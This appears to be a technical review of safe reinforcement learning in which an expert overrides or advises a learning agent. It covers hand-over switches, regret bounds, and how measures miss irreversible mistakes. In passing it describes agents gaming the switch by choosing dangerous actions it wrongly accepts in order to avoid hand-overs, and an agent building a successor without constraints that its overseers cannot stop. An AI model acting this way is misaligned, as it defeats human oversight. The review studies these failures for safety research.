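| Action | Expert's probability | Added chance of a fall | Likelihood switch, 1% | Likelihood switch, 0.005% | Added-risk switch, 0.0005 | Same switch, drift wrongly rated harmless |
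|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.9989 | 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Jog | 0.0001 | 0 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Drift | 0.000999 | 0.001 | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Step off | 0.000001 | 1 | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The expert drifts ten times as often as they jog, so no likelihood threshold can allow jogging and rule out drifting. A switch based on added risk can easily separate the two if its risk estimates are accurate.

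The last column shows what happens if it doesn't. If the estimate comes from 500 recorded drifts, there is a 61% chance that none of them ended in a fall, in which case the estimated risk of drifting is zero. The robot may then drift all the way, and it falls in nearly one run in ten. A likelihood switch set at 1% would have prevented this, even if nobody knew what drifting leads to.

It seems reasonable to start with a likelihood switch and let an added-risk estimate override it only for actions with many recorded outcomes. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand times, the estimate requires thousands of trials of that action, which is practical in a simulator but rarely elsewhere.

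### Recent methods built around a safe policy

Wendl and colleagues propose a method called SOOPER, in which the expert is a cautious policy trained in a simulator or from recordings. The switch works with a budget $d$ for the whole run. It hands over when

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,\bar C_e(s_t,a_t) \geq d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $\bar C_e$ is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the expert takes over after this action. The estimate uses a group of learned models of the environment and counts their disagreement as extra cost. As the models improve, the pessimism shrinks and the agent gets more freedom.

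The agent practises inside these models, where a run ends as soon as the switch would hand over. The agent is then credited with a low estimate of the reward the expert would have collected from there, so it has a reason to avoid a hand-over only when it can do better than the expert. Wendl and colleagues also add a reward for visiting states where the models disagree, so that the agent explores and the set of policies known to be safe can grow.

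They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, where regret is the gap between what the best safe policy would earn on its own runs and what the agent and expert earn together on theirs. The proofs assume smooth dynamics, well-calibrated models and an expert who is safe from the start under every plausible model.

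The budget makes sense for harm that builds up gradually, such as time spent over a speed limit, but it is harder to see how it protects against rare accidents. In the corridor with a budget of 1%, the harm recorded so far is zero until the robot falls, and each new drift adds only about 0.1% of estimated risk. So the switch accepts a drift at every step, and the robot falls in 9.5% of runs. The theorem doesn't cover a corridor with a drop, because it assumes smoothness, but rounding off the edge wouldn't seem to change the arithmetic. Keeping a running total of the *estimated* risk already accepted would solve the problem, because about ten drifts would use up the budget.

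SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the expert had trained on. None of the other methods tested, including SAILR, did so. Wendl and colleagues also used SOOPER to train a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the expert's reward and stayed within the cost limit. Another test compared a useful expert with one that only braked. Both kept the agent within the limit, but the agent learned faster with the useful expert, which also showed it how to do the task.

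Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, avoid hand-overs by never letting the agent act during training. The expert collects all the data, varying its actions enough to explore, and the agent learns from the results. Its final policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tilde e(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the learned value of an action and $\lambda$ sets how closely the agent keeps to the expert. The policy $\tilde e$ is the expert's, mixed with a small share of random choice so that no action has probability zero.

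That small random share weakens the protection. With the corridor expert's own probabilities, the agent would step off as often as it moves forward only if the learned value of stepping off were $13.8\lambda$ higher than that of moving forward. If 1% of the mixture is random, a difference of $5.7\lambda$ is enough. The learned values could be wrong by that much, since the agent has hardly any data on stepping off.

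Lim and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with holes and on balancing a pole on a cart. On the grid, the agent outperformed the expert that had collected its data, and it learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same expert. On the cart, when all the methods achieved the top score, this one kept the pole closer to upright than the others did. The method did poorly when actions were continuous and the expert's policy had to be estimated from a dataset. The safety of training depends on the expert never leaving the safe states, so the method requires finding such an expert.

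### Whose failures the count measures

If a corridor robot proposes stepping off at every step, a likelihood switch rejects every proposal and the expert takes every step instead. The pair falls about once in 5,000 runs. This violation count is as good as the expert's, but without the switch the robot would fall on its first step. The *hand-over rate*, which is 100% here, reveals the difference.

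*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (EGPO) reports a similar case. Without the penalty on hand-overs, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, and the expert kept taking over. When tested without the expert, the agent completed none of its runs.

A low hand-over rate can mislead too, because each hand-over changes the states that follow. For example, the robot that drifts from the middle once in a thousand steps can't get off the lip after it drifts. If the switch rejects drifting, the expert's action replaces the first drift, and the robot almost never reaches the lip. The hand-over rate is then only 0.1% of steps, and the joint runs contain almost no data on how the robot behaves on the lip. Alone, the robot would fall about once in 200 runs, 25 times as often as the expert.

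There is a way to draw a conclusion about the agent from joint runs. Until the first hand-over, the agent behaves exactly as it would alone. Wagener and colleagues use this to prove that

$$P(\text{failure, agent alone}) \leq P(\text{failure, joint control}) + P(\text{at least one hand-over}).$$

For the robot that can't leave the lip, the limit is about 9.5%, as it was when measured on the expert's recordings.

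The bound depends on the share of *runs* with a hand-over, which can be large even when the share of steps is small. In 100-step runs, for example, hand-overs on 1% of steps might mean one in every run, which makes the bound uninformative. They might also all fall in one run out of a hundred, in which case the agent alone fails at most about one percentage point more often than the pair. An evaluator should report both shares next to the failure count.

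The hand-over rate also depends on the threshold. Xue and colleagues report that the rate fell quickly with their value-based switch and stayed high with EGPO's switch. They had chosen their thresholds to keep the average rate below 5%, so part of the difference is due to that choice. Comparing rates between methods is informative only if the switches are about equally good at catching dangerous actions.

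A hand-over rate that falls during training is usually a good sign. Wendl and colleagues plot the number of hand-overs alongside reward and cost, and on two tasks it fell as the agent learned. When they stopped ending the agent's practice runs at a hand-over, the agent kept incurring high costs because nothing in its training discouraged it from relying on the expert. But discouraging hand-overs also gives the agent an incentive to find dangerous actions that the switch wrongly accepts. In the corridor, if the switch treats drifting as harmless, the robot can bring its hand-over rate to zero by drifting all the way. To distinguish this from real improvement, an evaluator can score the accepted actions with a risk estimate that played no part in training, or run the agent without the expert in a simulator.

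## What has been proved about agents that ask an expert for help

The switches described so far can block an action only if they have the expert's probabilities or an estimate of the harm. An agent that starts with neither can still stay safe if it asks the expert for help at the right times. Researchers have proved this under several sets of assumptions, but the agent often needs many queries or a lot of computation.

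An agent that learns by trial and error can't tell whether an untried action is good or fatal until it takes it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates this with two worlds that are identical except that the safe action and the fatal action are swapped. The fatal action leads to a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never recover the lost value. Whatever rule the agent follows, it does badly in at least one of the two worlds.

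Theorists measure an agent's losses as regret against a reference policy. If regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the length of the run, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent in a trap loses something at every later step, so its regret can't be sublinear. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps or by resetting the agent after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for resets explore at random and end up entering every trap they encounter. This makes them unsuitable for tasks such as surgery, though they are acceptable in a simulator.

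### Acting only when every hypothesis allows it

Kosoy gives the agent a finite list of $N$ hypotheses. Each describes how the world works and how the expert acts in it, and one of them is true. There are finitely many states and actions. In every state, the expert must never take an action that lowers the best value still attainable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with a probability above some $\varepsilon$. An expert can meet both conditions and still be mediocre. Kosoy's earlier work, in which only the expert could see the reward, also required the expert's most likely action to be optimal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* dropped that requirement and let the agent see the reward.

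The agent works in intervals of fixed length. At the start of each interval, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the expert would never take that action under any one of the hypotheses it still holds. If so, the agent asks for help and the expert acts instead. The agent then updates its beliefs using the expert's action and the next state, and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

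Suppose a robot is in a dark corridor with a drop along one side, but it doesn't know which side. At each step it can go left, go right or wait. Going along the safe side earns 1 point and waiting earns nothing. The robot has two hypotheses, each with probability one half:

| Hypothesis | Expert goes left | Expert goes right | Expert waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop on the right | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
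| Drop on the left | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose the drop is on the right, and the robot samples that hypothesis and plans to go left. The expert would never go left if the drop were there, so the robot asks. Nine times out of ten the expert waits, and the robot learns nothing because waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses. It takes ten queries on average for the expert to go left. The robot can then rule out the false hypothesis and walk along the left side without asking again. It has taken no risk, and from then on it earns ten times as much per step as the expert. An agent that always asked would be just as safe but would never earn more than the expert.

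The threshold $\eta$ lets the agent take small risks. If a draught from one side lowers the probability of "drop on the left" to 0.9%, a robot with a threshold of 1% discards that hypothesis and goes left without asking. It is wrong in about one such case in 110. Without the threshold, the robot would keep asking because of hypotheses it has almost ruled out.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy on that policy's own run, so if the agent falls at the first step, all the reward it loses as a result counts as regret. The theorem discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which gives the agent a horizon of roughly $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Regret grows like $h^{3/4}$ and the number of queries like $h^{1/4}$. Over a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constants, the agent loses about 32,000 steps' worth of reward and makes only 32 queries. It needs so few because it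 asks only when its hypotheses disagree about what the expert might do. On average, the agent therefore learns at least a certain amount from each answer, and it has only $\ln N$ nats to learn in total.

The constants are large, however. As a share of the greatest possible reward, the bound on regret is

$$C\left[\frac{N^6 \ln N \,\left(1/\varepsilon + |A|\right)\left(\bar t + 1\right)}{h}\right]^{1/4},$$

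where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ reflects how costly recoverable errors are, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With 1,000 hypotheses and $C = 1$, the bound allows the agent to lose everything unless the horizon is longer than $10^{19}$ steps. A real agent might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't promise it. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance, because $\eta$ and the length of the intervals depend on it.

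The condition that the expert never enters a trap is also strict. The agent checks only whether the expert's probability for an action is zero. The careful corridor expert steps off the edge once in a million steps, so the true hypothesis gives stepping off a nonzero probability. The check would therefore let the robot step off as often as its plan required.

*New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, acknowledges that the models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". It also describes an extension in which, under further assumptions, nothing ever tampers with the channels that carry the agent's reward and the expert's advice, and even the expert can't lead the agent into a state where those channels are corrupted.

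### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, which can include every world a computer program could simulate. The world may depend on the whole history and need not return to an earlier state. The agent must give the true world and the expert's true policy nonzero initial probability, and every reward it actually receives must be above some positive minimum.

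The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it relies on the expert to show it better ways of acting. It draws one model of the world and one model of the expert from its beliefs and calculates the expected reward that expert would get in that world. It asks for help if this reward exceeds the worst-case expected reward of its own plan by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever every plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

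The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, however long it runs. Only the expert can do that. Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world $\mu$, and $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of a twin world. The twin is identical to the true world until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero forever.

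The two worlds can't be distinguished by observation until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds the agent plans for. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks for help. This can fail only if misleading observations lead the agent to assign a very low probability to the true world, and the chance that that probability ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$.

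The Bayesian imitator of Cohen and colleagues was unsafe because of a similar twin, an expert who steps off the edge when a red light comes on. The pessimistic agent can't rule out a twin world in which the red light ends all reward, so it asks the expert for help when the light first comes on. The expert walks forward and the robot receives a positive reward, which refutes that twin. The robot still avoids stepping off under a red light, because another twin, in which doing so ends all reward, remains plausible.

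Nobody has to describe the catastrophe in advance or recognise it when it happens. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the twin's initial probability is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the expert act for a while first, which should raise the probability of the true world and of its twins. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good.

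The theorem no longer applies to an event once it has happened. After the corridor expert has drifted along the lip once, the theorem gives no assurance that the robot won't drift, although it still covers drifting ten steps in a row, which would be a new event.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the expert would earn from the same point in the agent's history, and that the probability of the agent asking for help falls to zero. Both results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long they take. There is also no practical way to run the agent unless its list of worlds is very simple.

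In one of their examples, the expert tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, "heads" and "tails", which earn 1 and 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An evaluator who compared how often the agent and the expert choose each action in the states the agent reaches would eventually be certain that the agent departs from the expert. Yet if the agent is pessimistic enough and a program can easily check which actions the expert would never take, the agent will probably never take any of them.

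### Local generalization

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* uses distances between states instead of beliefs about whole worlds, which are hard to compute. The payoff $\mu_t(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. In the corridor, going forward has a payoff of 1, drifting has 0.999, and stepping off has 0. The chance of finishing the whole run without catastrophe is the product of the payoffs.

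The agent never sees these payoffs, because in practice one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from what the expert does when asked. Regret is the expert's product minus the agent's, both calculated on the states the agent meets. The goal is for *total* regret to approach zero as runs get longer. Sublinear regret would be too weak a goal, since a robot that is destroyed in a fall once in a million steps has a tiny average loss.

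To use an answer in more than one state, the agent relies on *local generalization*. If $e(s)$ is the expert's action in state $s$, the assumption is that for some number $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(s, e(s)) - \mu_t(s, e(s'))\right| \leq L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

In words, copying what the expert did in a similar state is almost as safe as doing what the expert would do here. Suppose the expert sometimes steps 10 centimetres to the right when 30 centimetres from the drop. Copying that step 5 centimetres from the drop is fatal. The payoff changes by 1 over 25 centimetres, so $L$ is at least 4 per metre, and the guarantees get weaker in proportion to $L$.

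In a medical example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that records only size, but a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs an accurate measure of how far the present state is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know the better description or the value of $L$.

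### Why similar states aren't enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that if an agent's number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the run, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This holds even if the expert is perfectly safe and the agent knows $L$ and all the states in advance.

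In the proof, each state is a random point between 0 and 1, an interval divided into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small danger that is greatest in the middle and falls to zero at the ends. Because both actions are safe at the ends, the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. The agent therefore can't use an expert's answer in one section to learn which action is safe in the others.

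With $L = 1$ and 10,000 sections, the wrong action has at most a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. It therefore takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average one-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Its chance of finishing the run without one is about one in 77,000.

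The agent fails here because the expert's policy has no pattern it could learn. The theorem showing that an agent can avoid catastrophe assumes that the policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. One measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of states to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as runs get longer. The theorem requires either a finite VC dimension and states that are spread out enough, or a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that works even if an adversary picks the states. But without local generalization, the agent can't avoid catastrophe even when the class has finite VC dimension.

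### The algorithm and its price

Plaut and colleagues improved on the earlier algorithm and extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward. Their agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that fail to predict the expert's answers. In each state it uses the weights to propose an action, then looks for the nearest recorded state in which the expert took that action. If there is none within a distance $r$, the current state is too unfamiliar and the agent lets the expert decide. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks the expert at randomly chosen steps, so that it can correct the weights in familiar states.

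The analysis multiplies the number of mistakes by the cost of each. If the agent makes about $k$ random queries in $T$ steps, standard learning theory limits its mistakes to about $T/k$, apart from constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds at most $Lr$ to the danger, because the expert took the same action within a distance $r$. For states with $n$ dimensions, Plaut and colleagues choose

$$k = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}, \qquad r = T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}},$$

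so the total added danger is about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which approaches zero as runs get longer. This is what the formulas give for a million steps if all the constants are 1:

| Dimensions of the state | Queries | Mistakes | Distance $r$ | Total added danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The agent asks for help more often as the number of dimensions grows, because it needs a recorded example near every state it might reach, and the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In one dimension it asks at about 3% of its steps. In ten dimensions it asks at more than half of them and still has only a weak guarantee. With 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than a camera image has, it would ask at 99% of steps. The earlier algorithm balanced queries against danger differently,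 making about 100,000 queries in one dimension for an added danger of 0.01.

The measure used so far compares both policies on the states the agent reaches, so it does not penalize a robot that has wandered somewhere useless but harmless, even if the expert would have been somewhere better. The earlier paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible moves and no resets while its regret and number of queries both grow sublinearly. Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, if local generalization also holds for how actions change the state.

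The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the limit on added danger holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. For any set of states, one such function gives the chance of moving into it, so the agent's chance of being in that set must stay close to the expert's. Regret in reward is then at most $T+1$ times the limit on added danger. This regret compares the expert's own run with the agent's own run from the same start, so it includes everything the agent loses by entering a trap.

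This bound grows with the same exponent as the number of queries. In one dimension, the agent may lose about 32,000 of a possible million points of reward, and in ten dimensions about 530,000.

Plaut and colleagues say their guarantee of sublinear regret appears to be the first for worlds with irreversible moves and infinitely many states. Kosoy's agent needs a finite world, but it can approach the best possible reward with a mediocre expert, whereas theirs is only guaranteed to approach the expert's own reward. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of distance, a full view of the state and a known class of policies that contains the expert's, and preparing the list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation. They suggest that recordings made in advance could greatly reduce the number of queries, since the agent would no longer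 have to cover the whole space with queries.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no expert to ask but can choose to do nothing, and has a baseline policy that works in familiar situations. When every situation is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions help, and sublinear regret is impossible. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can achieve sublinear regret, but the bound again gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows.

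### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen return to agents with beliefs about every computable world, and look for a simpler way to make them cautious than planning for the worst case. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that they could be as low as $-B$, for some large $B$. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose.

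Most of the time the agent maximises its expected reward. If the value it predicts falls to $-1$ or below, it lets one of its experts act for that step. At each step $t$, it also has a probability $t^{-1/3}$ of handing control to a randomly chosen expert, who acts for a while so that the agent can learn.

If the agent gives probability $p$ to a future in which every reward is $-B$, its predicted value is at most

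$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-B) = 1 - (B+1)\,p.$$

This is $-1$ or less whenever $p$ is at least $2/(B+1)$. If $B$ is a million, a chance of two in a million is enough to make the agent hand over.

A new event raises $p$ because the agent's beliefs include worlds that behave normally until that event and then pay $-B$ forever. The shorter the program that recognises the event, the more probable such a world is. If the shortest one is $K(E)$ bits long, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

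$$B \geq 2^{K(E)+C}$$

is enough to ensure that the agent's own reward-maximising policy never triggers $E$ before an expert has done so. $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one doesn't get weaker when the true world is complicated.

It also gives some protection against an expert's occasional mistakes. If $B$ is 1,000 times larger than the theorem requires, the experts must have triggered the event at least 36 times before the agent's own policy can trigger it. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the protection ends once the event has happened a single time.

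Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the required $B$, and so doubles the limit on how many steps the agent may hand over for safety. The limit is $\frac{B}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$, where $w_\mu$ is the initial probability of the true world. If the event takes 20 bits to describe, the true world takes 100, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $C$ is zero, the limit is about 7 billion steps. Because the limit is finite, the share of steps handed over for safety falls to zero. But a catastrophe worth worrying about probably takes far more than 20 bits to describe, which would make the limit much larger.

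The random hand-overs are also frequent. With the theorem's schedule and the same $\gamma$, they alone put the experts in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and still about 26% of the time around step one billion.

The agent's performance guarantee allows for several experts. At all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, the agent's expected future reward is close to or higher than that of the best expert starting from the same point, and the best expert can differ from point to point. Ignoring constants, the exceptions would number about 10,000 in a million steps. But the full bound contains a factor of roughly $B^2$, and when $B$ is a million, the bound isn't useful until the run is longer than $10^{38}$ steps. Like Cohen and Hutter's result, the guarantee starts each comparison from the agent's own history, so it doesn't count what the agent has already lost for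 good.

Ebtekar and Cohen list several limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly. They hope that large neural networks approximate its method of prediction well enough for a practical version, but have not tested one. The agent avoids good novelty as well as bad. If an outcome requires more skill than any expert has, the agent may never reach it, because reaching it would be unprecedented. More adventurous experts would help, if someone could first establish that they are safe.

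The last problem they raise is that the agent might build a successor without its constraints. An expert who then took over from the original agent might have no way to stop the new one. The theorem should rule this out if building a successor has a short enough description and no expert has ever done it. But experts may write and run programs every day, and distinguishing a successor from those programs could take a long description.

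## Why agreement can look good after an irreversible mistake

Several guarantees for agents that ask for help compare the agent with an expert starting from the agent's current state, so they don't count anything the agent has permanently lost. Plaut and colleagues show how large this uncounted loss can be with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent makes one choice, which leads either to Heaven, where every later step gives a high reward, or to Hell, where every later step gives a low one. The agent can never leave either place, and nothing it does there changes the reward.

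Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps. The first step is the choice between Heaven and Hell, which gives no points. Each later step gives 1 point in Heaven and 0 in Hell. The expert chooses Heaven and gets 999 points. The agent chooses Hell, then does exactly what the expert would do there. It agrees with the expert on 99.9% of its steps but gets 0 points, so its regret against the expert's own run is 999, the largest possible.

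The agreement score rises while the agent is stuck in Hell, from 99% after 100 steps to 99.99% after 10,000. If the evaluator looks only at the latest 100 steps, agreement is perfect from step 101 onwards. By contrast, an agent that goes to Heaven and then disagrees with the expert on 50 harmless steps scores 95%, yet earns all 999 points.

### Worse actions and worse states

Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts by working out what the expert's actions would earn at the states the agent reached. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for one step, $s_t$ and $a_t$ the agent's states and actions, $s_t^e$ the states in the expert's own run, and $e(s)$ the expert's action in state $s$. Then the regret is

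$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t^e, e(s_t^e)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, e(s_t))\Big]}_{\text{state part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, e(s_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big]}_{\text{action part}}.$$

The action part is what the agent loses by acting worse than the expert would in the states the agent reaches. The state part is what it loses because those states are worse than the ones the expert would have reached.

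Suppose the agent receives 0.1 points for each step in Hell where it acts as the expert would, and nothing otherwise. It acts differently from the expert in 50 of its 999 steps there, so it earns 94.9 points. The expert's actions in the same states would earn 99.9, and the expert's own run earns 999. The state part is therefore 999 − 99.9 = 899.1, and the action part is 99.9 − 94.9 = 5.

In the original problem, where Hell gives no reward, the action part is zero. Even the fatal choice adds nothing to it, because the formula includes only immediate rewards and both actions give zero reward at that step.

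An agreement score gives information only about the action part. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each disagreement adds at most 1 to the action part, so the action part is at most the expected number of disagreements. The number of disagreements doesn't limit the state part in this way, and the state part can even be negative. The agent gets the best possible result, 999 points more than the expert, if it goes to Heaven and the expert goes to Hell. They still agree on 99.9% of steps, which is the same score as in the worst possible result.

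### When the action part limits the whole

The theorem behind Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, which limits regret to $T+1$ times the added danger, does bound the whole by the action part. But it requires the action part to be small for every reasonable way of scoring actions, including ways unrelated to the real reward.

One such score is an action's chance of leading into a chosen set of states. At each step, the gap between the agent's and expert's state distributions grows by at most the difference between the next-state distributions that their actions produce from the agent's state. If these differences add up to at most $R$ over $T$ steps, the state part is at most $TR$ and the action part adds at most $R$. With $R = 0.01$, the agent loses at most about 10 points in 1,000 steps.

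In Heaven or Hell, the expert's first action scores 1 for reaching Heaven and the agent's scores 0. $R$ is therefore 1, and the bound is 1,001 points, which is no help. A small action part measured with one reward in one world proves very little. Plaut and colleagues likewise point out that avoiding catastrophes in one particular world doesn't generally ensure a high reward there. The theorem requires an algorithm guaranteed to do well under every score that satisfies local generalization. $R$ also has to shrink towards zero as runs get longer, because the theorem multiplies it by the length of the run.

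### The same gap in standard measures of success

Measures that don't involve an expert can have the same fault. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, define regret as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^*(s_t) - V_t^{\pi}(s_t)\right],$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the most discounted reward that any policy could expect from the agent's current state, and $V_t^{\pi}(s_t)$ is what the agent itself can expect from there. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, subtract the rewards the agent actually received:

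$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\gamma)V^*(s_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ converts a discounted total into an average per step. An older measure, average-reward regret, instead uses the highest long-run average reward attainable from the current state. All three measures restart the ideal policy at every step from the agent's current state.

Another common measure, the sample complexity of exploration, counts the steps at which the agent's expected future reward is more than a set amount below the best possible. Ji and Li (2023) point out in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* that this count does not reflect how large the shortfall is at those steps.

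Here is how two agents do on these measures in a 1,000-step run of Heaven or Hell, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and an expert who goes to Heaven:

| Measure | Agent goes to Heaven | Agent goes to Hell |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the expert | 0% | 0.1% |
| Regret against the expert's own run | 0 | 999 |
| Discounted regret (He and colleagues) | 0 | 99 |
| Discounted regret (Liu and Su) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
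| Average-reward regret from the current state | 1 | 1 |
| Steps that fall short by more than 1 point | 0 | 1 |

Liu and Su's measure and average-reward regret both give the two agents the same score, because each agent misses a reward at the first step and then collects all the reward available where it ends up. The measure that He and colleagues use separates the two agents, but its penalty for going to Hell stays at 99 however long the run is, whereas regret against the expert's own run would be 999,999 over a million steps.

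Ji and Li use a variant that evaluates the agent at each step as if it stopped learning and kept its current policy. This changes the outcome expected from the agent's current state, but the comparison still starts from that state.

If an agent really is reset after each training episode, a trap can lose it at most the reward from the rest of one episode. But suppose a robot can earn one point per step over ten 100-step episodes, and on the first step of the first episode it falls into a pit and nobody lifts it out. If the evaluator compares the robot in each episode with the best policy from its position at the start of that episode, the robot's regret is 99 in the first episode and zero in the other nine, because no policy can do better from the bottom of the pit. The total regret leaves out the 900 points the robot could have earned in those nine episodes if it hadn't fallen.

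### Agents that must try everything

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any computable world, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. The strong version requires the gap between the two to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that the gap's average over time does. An agent in a trap meets this standard easily, because the best policy would do no better from there.

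The standard penalises missed opportunities but not falling into traps, so it pushes agents towards traps. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try, infinitely often, every computable way of behaving for a set number of steps.

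To prove this, they suppose that the agent stops after 50 tries. They then imagine a second world identical to the real one until the 51st try, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The agent never makes that try, so it can't tell the two worlds apart and behaves the same in both. In the second world, it therefore passes up the chance of maximum reward forever every time the situation recurs, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do.

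Suppose some behaviour destroys the agent one time in a thousand. The agent has to keep trying it, and after 5,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of having survived. Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that any given event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. They describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it became unable to do so. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which may still have such opportunities, but only in situations that don't recur regularly.

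The theorem assumes that no agent can keep its rewards close to the maximum forever in the real world, which rules out a place like Plaut and colleagues' Heaven. However, the three asymptotically optimal agents reviewed in the paper try everything even without this assumption.

An agent that only maximises expected reward can stop exploring. The paper gives an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action either always gives 0 or gives 1 at every step after some unknown time. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the risky action once is worthwhile because it raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if a try at step 100 fails, the agent becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then lower the expected average below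 0.46, so the agent sticks to the safe action. It may therefore miss large rewards at step 200, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider its behaviour reasonable.

### Why researchers still use these measures

The main reason is that no agent can do well against a separate run without help, as Kosoy's two worlds with the safe and fatal actions swapped show. If the actions in Heaven or Hell may be swapped in the same way, the agent's expected regret over 1,000 steps is at least 499.5 in one of the two versions. A test that every algorithm fails can't show which one learns best. A comparison that starts afresh at each step can show this, because one unlucky guess doesn't outweigh everything the agent does later.

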